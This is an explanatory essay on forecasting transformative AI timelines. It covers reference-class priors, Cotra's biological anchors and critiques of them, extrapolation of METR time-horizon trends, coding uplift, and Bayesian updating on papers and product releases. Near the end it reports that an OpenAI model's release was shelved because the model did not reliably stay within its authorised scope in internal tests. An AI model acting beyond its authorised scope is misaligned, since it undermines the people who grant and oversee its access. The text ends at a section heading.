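Davidson looked for that reason in reference classes, the sets of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. He used four, and considered all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The last column applies the formula for calendar years, counting from 1956:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
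| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

The conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson nevertheless gave this class the least weight, because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. He gave the most weight to ambitious technologies, where the data are much worse. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they are all successes. Leaving out fields that have not yet succeeded makes success look faster and more likely than it is, so he adjusted his cautious estimate to account for this.

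Two careful people can know all these facts and still choose differently. One may prefer a class with good records, while the other insists on close resemblance to AGI. More data on conjectures wouldn't settle whether AGI resembles a conjecture. They may also describe AGI differently. AGI is a goal that a well-funded field has pursued for decades, and such fields often succeed. It would also transform nearly all work, and Davidson counted at most two such transformations in history. Both descriptions are true, but the first supports a much higher probability.

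A forecaster can test a reference class by applying it to other cases. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, pointed out that the same prior should also cover mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If the method gave each of these a good chance within a decade, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson's class of technologies under development in 2020 is meant to prevent this. He assumed that scientific fields were working on ten transformative technologies and expected, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. He based his ceiling of 1/100 on this reasoning, although he had little confidence in the exact number.

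If no reference class is clearly right, the forecaster can average over several. Whatever happens, the Brier score of the averaged probability is never worse than the average score of the separate probabilities. Averaging also keeps her from relying on one contestable analogy. But she has to decide whether to average the first-trial probabilities or the forecasts they produce. Suppose that in 1956 she gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/1,000. Averaging these and then applying the formula gives a 9% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Applying the formula to each gives forecasts of 12.4% and 1.5%, which average to 7%.

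Neither calculation uses the absence of AGI since 1956 to update the weights on the two classes. If 1/50 was right, the chance of still having no AGI by 2020 was 43%, compared with 94% if 1/1,000 was right. The absence of AGI is therefore evidence against the optimistic class, and its weight should fall from 50% to about 32%. With the new weights, the forecast is 5%. Davidson reweighted his own mixture in this way. Reweighting can't correct an error that every class shares.

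Davidson's framework also ignores how capable AI systems have become. For a given amount of research and computing, it gives the same forecast whether the systems are nearly as capable as people or far less capable. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI. As systems improve, the omission could make the probabilities too low.

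### Biological Anchors

Eight months before Davidson's report, his colleague Ajeya Cotra had tried to estimate how far away the goal was. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated computing power as the main obstacle to transformative AI (TAI). Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". Her model has five steps:

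1. Take a biological quantity, such as the computation in a human brain during childhood, as a guide to what training such a system might require.
2. Convert it into the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training would take with the methods of 2020.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce that number.
4. Estimate how many operations a developer will be able to afford each year, from the falling price of computing and the growing willingness to spend.
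5. For each future year, calculate the probability that the affordable number exceeds the required one.

The anchors are biological quantities that span about 17 orders of magnitude. Davidson used two of them. He put the computation a brain does over 30 years at about 10²⁴ FLOP, and he used Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the nervous systems in the course of evolution. Other anchors lie between these, including several for the computation needed to train a network, about as powerful as a brain, on tasks of different lengths. Cotra weighted the anchors and left a 10% probability that all of them were far too low.

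To see how Cotra's model produces a date, suppose training requires 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³, so the gap is a factor of 10¹². If better algorithms and more computing together multiply effective computing by 2.5 each year, closing the gap takes 12/log₁₀(2.5), or about 30 years, and the date is 2050. The model repeats this calculation for a range of requirements. Its median date was 2053, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a review Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026.

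Open Philanthropy had thus published one report with a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s and another with a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from what each author allowed as evidence. Cotra based her forecast on an estimate of how far AI still had to go, while Davidson deliberately excluded any such estimate.

### What the post-mortems found

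Nobody can score a forecast with a median of 2053 in 2026, but several of the model's inputs are already measurable. Alexander relied on Crox's comparison of Cotra's forecasts for these inputs with Epoch AI data. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, which Alexander finds impressive because she was in effect predicting the data-centre boom. She left out the length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure is about 200%, a threefold improvement.

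Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of about 72% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test with a clear score. Later research indicated that progress was much faster at the frontier than on an easy task like AlexNet's, where researchers had already found most of the improvements, so 72% would have been far too low even without her adjustment.

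However, algorithms may be only about half of the explanation. Crox reports that effective computing grew 2.5-fold a year under the original settings of Davidson's later model, which builds on Cotra's. If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, as Alexander's comparison implies, physical computing grew about 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in Epoch's data. Small errors in spending, prices and the length of training runs multiplied to produce that gap. In the example above, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone shortens the wait from 30 years to 16, and correcting physical computing alone shortens it to 18. Correcting both shortens it to 12, which moves the date from 2050 to 2032.

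The amount of computing that AGI requires is the hardest input to check. To estimate it, Cotra judged that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contain almost no information about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander, who had written about Cotra's report at length, wondered whether everyone had missed this.

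The evolution anchor has drawn more ridicule because over 90% of the computation in it comes from nematode worms. Alexander defends the model by pointing out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. If Cotra had kept only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks that last hours to days, her result would barely have changed. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects this defence. It argues that averaging removes random error only if the process that produced the estimates was sound, and that a process that gave weight to an anchor based mostly on worms was not. This develops an older objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody can get good numbers about something they don't understand. The objection is fair to the anchors, but it applies less to the rest of the model, since spending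 and prices are ordinary quantities and Cotra forecast them well.

Crox's update of Davidson's model shows how much the predicted date still depends on the assumed computing requirement. Davidson's later model, published in 2023, added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and it predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox first put in Epoch's growth rates, which moved the date to late 2034. He then replaced the requirement based on biological anchors with one based on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This lowered the computing needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP and moved the date about six years earlier, to late 2028, though he admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. His aggressive, central and conservative scenarios put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, with a mean of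 2030.

It is too early to conclude, as the reply on LessWrong does, that Cotra was simply wrong and Yudkowsky right. A median of 2053 leaves half the probability for earlier dates, and Cotra originally gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036. If it arrives in 2032, her forecast will score worse than one that gave early dates more weight, but she had not ruled that out. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised the probability by 2036 to 35%.

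That revision is now part of a dispute about how Cotra arrived at her original date. In the comments on Alexander's review at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure may have determined the date in advance. On this view, if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, since the study she used was the only suitable one and her other inputs were mostly correct. The reader answered that she did have room, because her 2022 revision contained about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

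Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent stress tests of such models, partly because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions. Davidson was open about sometimes using his sense of a reasonable probability for AGI to narrow down his inputs. This is legitimate, since an absurd result is a reason to doubt the assumptions behind it. But to the extent that a forecaster chooses her inputs to produce a believable date, the date is not independent evidence for what she already believed.

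## Extrapolating measured trends

To use the measured progress of AI systems, which Davidson's framework leaves out, a forecaster can fit a line to past results and extend it to the level she cares about. She has to choose four things:

- The measure is the quantity she follows, such as a benchmark score or METR's time horizon.
- The scale determines what counts as steady progress, for example equal gains in percentage points or equal numbers of doublings.
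- The window is the period from which she takes past results.
- The threshold is the value that stands for the milestone.

If the quantity grows exponentially, the date follows from

waiting time = log₂(threshold ÷ current value) × doubling time

Reasonable people can disagree about each choice, so a single date from this formula looks more certain than it is. A forecaster should repeat the calculation with other defensible choices and use the spread of the resulting dates to set the width of the forecast interval.

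### A worked example

To estimate a time horizon, METR has a model attempt software tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

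In the table that METR (2026) published in January, Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, about 31 times as long, so the horizon must double about five times to reach it. METR's doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for models since 2019. Counting from November 2025, these give the following dates:

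| Horizon to reach | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 2.9 | August 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.0 | February 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | December 2027 | December 2028 | June 2030 |

The choice of window moves the date for a month-long horizon by 17 months and the date for a year-long horizon by two and a half years. The gap widens because an error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings. An error in the current horizon matters less, since a factor of two moves every date by only one doubling time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, that puts a month-long horizon between April 2027 and January 2028.

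The projected date also depends on the starting point. METR first extrapolated the trend in early 2025, using a doubling time of about seven months, and projected a month-long horizon in 2030. The same doubling time gives July 2028 in the table, largely because models improved faster than that rate during 2025. If the latest record-holder is above the fitted line, starting from that model gives an earlier date than starting from the line.

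### Errors in the measured horizon

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) also estimated how much other reasonable changes to the analysis would matter. The last column below converts each change into a delay, at 131 days per doubling:

| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Delay |
|---|---|---|
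| The March correction | down by up to 20% | up to 6 weeks |
| A different curve for success rates | down by up to 35% | up to 12 weeks |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | down by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others | 14 weeks |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | down by about 30%, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | about 10 weeks, but anywhere from 0 to 25 |

These effects overlap, so she can't simply add them. But most of them lower the recent horizons, and several affect older models less, so they would also slow the trend and delay distant thresholds further.

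METR considers task selection a larger source of error than any of these. *How to game the METR plot* shows that a few tasks can determine a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours. Only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours.

The problem is worse for longer tasks. The suite in the January table has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people successfully completing only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. No task lasts more than 30 hours. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so a month of work is more than ten times the longest horizon it can measure reliably.

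Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Extrapolating the three doubling times to that date had given about nine, eight and seven hours. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). All three predictions are inside that interval, so the result could not show which trend was right. Extrapolating the fastest trend gave a 40-hour horizon by August, which METR's suite could not reliably test.

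### Choosing the window

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), raised the possibility that time horizons had grown faster since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), notes that only six data points supported the faster rate at the time. ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

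A trend fitted to a short window responds quickly to a real change, but a few unusually good models can make it look as if progress has sped up. The data alone rarely settle which window to use, so the forecaster has to ask what caused the faster progress and whether the cause will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, arguing that companies can't keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, once it takes a sizable share of their computing budgets.

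Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a more lasting cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week METR investigation of the company, published in November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If METR is right, a trend fitted to earlier years would be too slow. But this is one company's index, and a forecaster can't convert its points directly into doublings of the time horizon.

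Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for the LEAP panel, faced this choice in early 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts and explains that he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too slow. He says he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. That doesn't make his compromise unreasonable at the time, since the evidence for the faster trend was still thin.

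Averaging the doubling times of two trends hides a forecaster's uncertainty about which trend is right. The average of 89 and 196 days is about 142 days, which puts a month-long horizon in November 2027. A forecaster who trusts this averaged line will give a low probability to reaching that horizon by June 2027. If she instead gives each trend a 50% chance of being right and averages the probabilities they imply, she should say about 50%, because the faster trend reaches the threshold in February 2027 and the slower one not until July 2028.

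### Choosing the scale

A score in percent can't rise above 100%, so a straight line through past scores must eventually fail. It also misleads near the bottom of the range. A better scale for projecting such scores is usually the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Change in score | Percentage points | Size on the logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
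| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

Going from 2% to 4% is thus nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this and had treated such a gain more like one from 10% to 12%. (He describes the two larger steps as equal, which is exactly true on an ordinary logarithmic scale.)

The scale used to extrapolate a trend can change the forecast by years. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 10% to 20% in one year. If it keeps gaining ten points a year, it reaches 90% after seven more years. If it keeps doubling every year, it reaches 90% in just over two years and then passes 100%, which is impossible. If it keeps rising at a constant rate on the logit scale, it reaches 90% in about four and a half years.

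Todd's largest miss shows the limits of this remedy. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of about 25% in December 2024, and the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Extending the rise from 25% to 40% for another nine months gives 51% on a percentage scale and 53% on the logit scale, both far below 94%. The choice of scale makes little difference near 50%, and the forecast was wrong because the pace changed. Some of the jump may also reflect the corrections to the benchmark in June 2026.

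The logit scale also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. On a test with four answer choices, random guessing gets about 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. The forecaster should first rescale the scores so that the guessing rate becomes 0% and the highest achievable score becomes 100%.

Time horizons have no upper limit, so METR plots them on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether each doubling is equally hard for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates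 also predicted results better than METR's under several proper scoring rules.

This affects the windows that start in 2023 and 2024, when the best models had horizons of only a few minutes. Part of the rapid growth in those windows came from crossing the easy stretch. A forecaster can check the size of the effect by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which is 2.4 doublings of about 113 days each. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month in June 2027. This estimate uses only two models, but it suggests that progress was still fast beyond the easy stretch.

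Growth in time horizons may also stop being exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, accepts there is a good argument that growth must eventually speed up, since AGI could complete tasks of any length. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first five doublings take about four months less than at a constant rate. But infinitely many doublings take only 1,310 days in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that happens in early 2033.

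Five doublings of data could hardly distinguish these cases. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has a setting for this change in doubling time. According to METR's note, adjusting that setting can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The project defines this as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work.

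### When the test changes

In its January table, METR introduced a new version of its test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. When METR measured the same models again, the time horizon of an early GPT-4 model dropped from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The trend became steeper because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the trend since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the trend since 2024.

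The models had not changed. Using the old version's figures would have moved the two forecasts for a month-long horizon from September 2027 to March 2028 and from February 2027 to June 2027. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks they probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the 196-day figure combines results from both versions.

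In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) measured the change on seven models tested on both versions, plotting the logarithm of each new horizon against the logarithm of the old one. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same percentage and the doubling time was unaffected. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's new figures.

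But seven models are too few to detect small changes. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models with similar scores and noise. The answer can also depend on the scale. When he compares MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, across six models, the slope is 0.98 on the logit scale, which suggests that the new test hardly changes the differences between models, but 1.31 in percentage points, which suggests that it widens them.

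These comparisons are part of a wider audit of public evidence up to August 2026. Of the 62 AI systems Costa selected, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. A forecaster would need both to predict horizons from compute. The 35 systems that developers had released for anyone to download all had compute estimates but no METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

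Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record (73%) came from METR's programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the test could affect all of them. Fitting a line to them can therefore give a misleadingly narrow interval.

The audit is a single-author preprint. Costa chose the systems partly to study the link between computing and capability, which partly explains METR's large share, and the percentages describe his collection rather than AI research as a whole. The slope between METR's two versions is stronger evidence because it agrees with METR's own tables. Costa asks forecasters to state the test version, the software set-up and the method for linking old scores to new ones, and to check how well their method would have predicted past results.

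METR changed its test again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, but a forecaster who extends the January trend with new results should first compare the scores of models tested on both versions.

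### Whether the threshold amounts to the milestone

A forecast of a 167-hour horizon, even if accurate, predicts only a test result. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this objection in 2025, when many readers took METR's original trend as a forecast of AGI within five years. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the trend is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He considers the tasks contrived and the sample of people used to measure human completion times small and biased.

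METR agrees with much of the criticism of the tasks, which are self-contained and automatically scored, whereas many jobs require knowledge of earlier work, cooperation and judgments about vague goals. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If they also double every 131 days, they will reach any given threshold about two years later than software horizons do. A 50% success rate is also too low for work that needs 98% reliability. METR still defends the trend as a measure of the rate of progress on software and research tasks. Because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude, even large errors in individual values have a limited effect on the long-run slope.

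Data from real work now allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. The first claim is well supported. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon at OpenAI of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, was 12 hours.

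Whether the gap is growing depends on which success rate is used. By the same rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's trend since 2019 but slower than its trend since 2023. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, which fits Naam's finding that progress at 80% success was much slower than the benchmark trend implied. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only two task ranges, neither of which had a success rate near 80%.

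Performance also varies widely between kinds of work, which a single horizon doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If the milestone is automating all of AI research, such weaknesses could delay it long after the average task has become easy for models.

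The forecaster can estimate the threshold and the milestone separately. Suppose she gives a month-long horizon a 70% chance by the end of 2027, and thinks a system with that horizon would have a 30% chance of being able to do the research job. She should then give the milestone about 21%, plus a little for the chance that it arrives without the threshold. Giving the milestone 70% would be overconfident even if her trend were exactly right.

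### Coding uplift and revenue as further anchors

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, originally used time horizons to predict when an Automated Coder would arrive. In 2026 it added two other measures, because nobody knows what horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the summer of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives a date for the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

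This threshold is closer to the milestone than any time horizon, but current uplift is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff found an average uplift of 4, which may be too high because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the wait is 33 months if the current uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

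The other new measure is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. The project relates revenue to an index of AI capabilities, extends that relationship, and guesses a company's revenue when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing a company uses to serve customers. Each forecaster chooses how much weight to give the three measures, and the project combines the results. The resulting dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would need to adjust them.

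Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three measures gave him nearly the same date. However, he supplied the estimates for all three, and they feed into the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies. The forecasters tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, although one of them had already seen the results of the simple uplift model. Another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought his results looked too certain. To allow for things his model might have left out, he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

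## Updating on papers and product releases

New evidence about AI arrives almost every week, and much of it comes from companies that choose what to publish. A forecaster who starts with a probability from a base rate or a trend must decide how far each item should move it. The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the milestone will arrive on time than if it won't.

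### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A company then releases a model that does well on related tasks. She thinks there was an 80% chance of such a release by now if the milestone is going to arrive on time, and a 50% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The update is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

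A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 0.69, and converting back gives 0.69/1.69, or about 41%.

The second of the two probabilities is easy to forget. If such a release was 80% likely either way, the ratio is 1 and her forecast should stay at 30%, however impressive the model is. A release that matches the trend she was already extrapolating should therefore change her forecast little. And if she has already added the new score to her trend line and recalculated the date, multiplying by 1.6 as well would count the release twice.

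### Counting one release once

She usually reads about the same release several times, perhaps in the company's announcement, a newspaper article and a newsletter that reprints the scores. If she treats these as three independent pieces of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.6³, or about 4.1, and arrives at 64%. If the newspaper and the newsletter only repeat the announcement, her probability should still be 41%.

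The general rule for two pieces of evidence is

combined ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The newspaper would cover the company's announcement whether or not the milestone is near, so the second ratio is 1. An outside test of the same model can add evidence, because it might have failed to reproduce the company's score. If a successful test has a ratio of 1.25 given the announcement, the combined ratio is 2 and her forecast rises to 46%.

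Releases by different companies are harder to judge. Two laboratories may reach similar scores in the same month because both adopted the same technique, in which case the second release adds less evidence than the first.

### Who publishes what, and when

Each kind of public evidence has its own gaps:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who chooses to publish it | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
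| Paper | How a method performed in a particular experiment, often in enough detail for others to check | The researchers, and sometimes their employer | Usually months after the experiment |
| Developer's benchmark table | Scores on tests that the developer selected, with software that it also selected | The developer | On the day of the announcement, which can be months before outsiders can use the model |
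| System card (a developer's safety report on a model) | Dangerous capabilities and failures in the developer's own tests | The developer | Usually at release, so an unreleased model may never have one |
| Product | What customers can do at the price on offer, with the safeguards switched on | The developer | Weeks or months after the developer has the capability |
| Independent test | Performance under conditions that the developer did not set | The tester, although the developer may control access | From days to months after release |
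| Press report | What people claim and how others respond, but rarely a new measurement | The outlet and its sources | Within hours, or before the release if someone leaks it |

When a developer chooses which results to publish, a forecaster should consider the probability that she would see a result this good, which is higher than the probability that the model would achieve it on any one test. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of a large gain on a given benchmark if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. If she named the benchmark in advance, a large gain has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises her probability of fast progress from 30% to 56%. But if the developer runs five such benchmarks and advertises only one that went well, the chance of at least one large gain is 99% if progress is fast and 67% if it is slow, assuming the results are independent. The ratio drops to about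 1.5, and her probability should rise only to 39%.

Press reports can also disagree about what anyone has checked. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted computer code that he said proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. A later article in the same newspaper, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet announced a check that the code's formal statement matches the real problem. Both could be accurate if the specialists had only confirmed that the code runs, but a reader of only the first article would probably update too far.

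### Evidence that never appears

If a release would raise her probability, its absence should lower it. In the first example, the chance of no release was 20% if the milestone will arrive on time and 50% if it won't. The ratio is therefore 0.4, which lowers her probability from 30% to 15%. This assumes she doesn't know why the release didn't happen. If she knows the reason, she has to ask how probable that reason was in each case.

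OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company could have this problem with a very capable model or a mediocre one, so the likelihood ratio for a question about capability should be close to 1. The news is strong evidence for "no" on a question that requires a public release by the end of the year. It also counts against a milestone that requires an AI agent companies can trust to work unsupervised.

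Outsiders can't test a shelved model, so a company's best available product can be less capable than its best model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes results from an internal model that the company considers significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. But a company's silence is evidence of secret progress only if companies are more likely to stay silent when they have made progress.

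### How forecasts moved after o3

The AI Digest survey is a rare natural experiment because OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened and a month before it closed. The largest surprise was on FrontierMath, where the best score rose from 2% to about 25%.

Epoch AI later reviewed the survey and reported that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, because AI Digest noted that o3 had already exceeded the earlier median. The actual result was 40.7%, so the median rose from about 11% to about 51%. Respondents were right to raise their forecasts a long way, and the error shrank by two thirds, but the median rose about 40 points when 30 would have been enough.

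The two medians come from different respondents, and AI Digest didn't assign people to answer before or after the announcement. People who filled in the survey in January may have expected faster progress anyway. That could hardly explain a jump from 11% to 51%, but it might explain an overshoot of ten points.

Another possible explanation is that the announced score was higher than outsiders would have measured. OpenAI's internal evaluation gave o3 about 25%, but the survey organisers used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question, and o3's highest score in those was about 18.7%. Suppose respondents started from 25% and expected a rise to 51%. The same rise on the logit scale from 18.7% leads to about 42%, almost exactly the actual result. The close match is partly luck, since the medians are approximate, but it suggests that much of the apparent overreaction could have come from comparing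 two testers' scores.

Respondents had some reasons to treat OpenAI's numbers with caution. AI Digest marked the FrontierMath score as unconfirmed because nobody outside OpenAI knew how much the test had cost to run. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to all but 50 of the problems and solutions, although this doesn't show that it trained o3 on them. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but AI Digest rejected the score, saying the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem.

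The Epoch AI reviewer had updated too far himself. In May 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. He had assumed that a model able to solve most of the graduate-level problems would score about 75%. But the benchmark's difficulty levels did not neatly separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

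### Why forecasters underestimated Cybench scores

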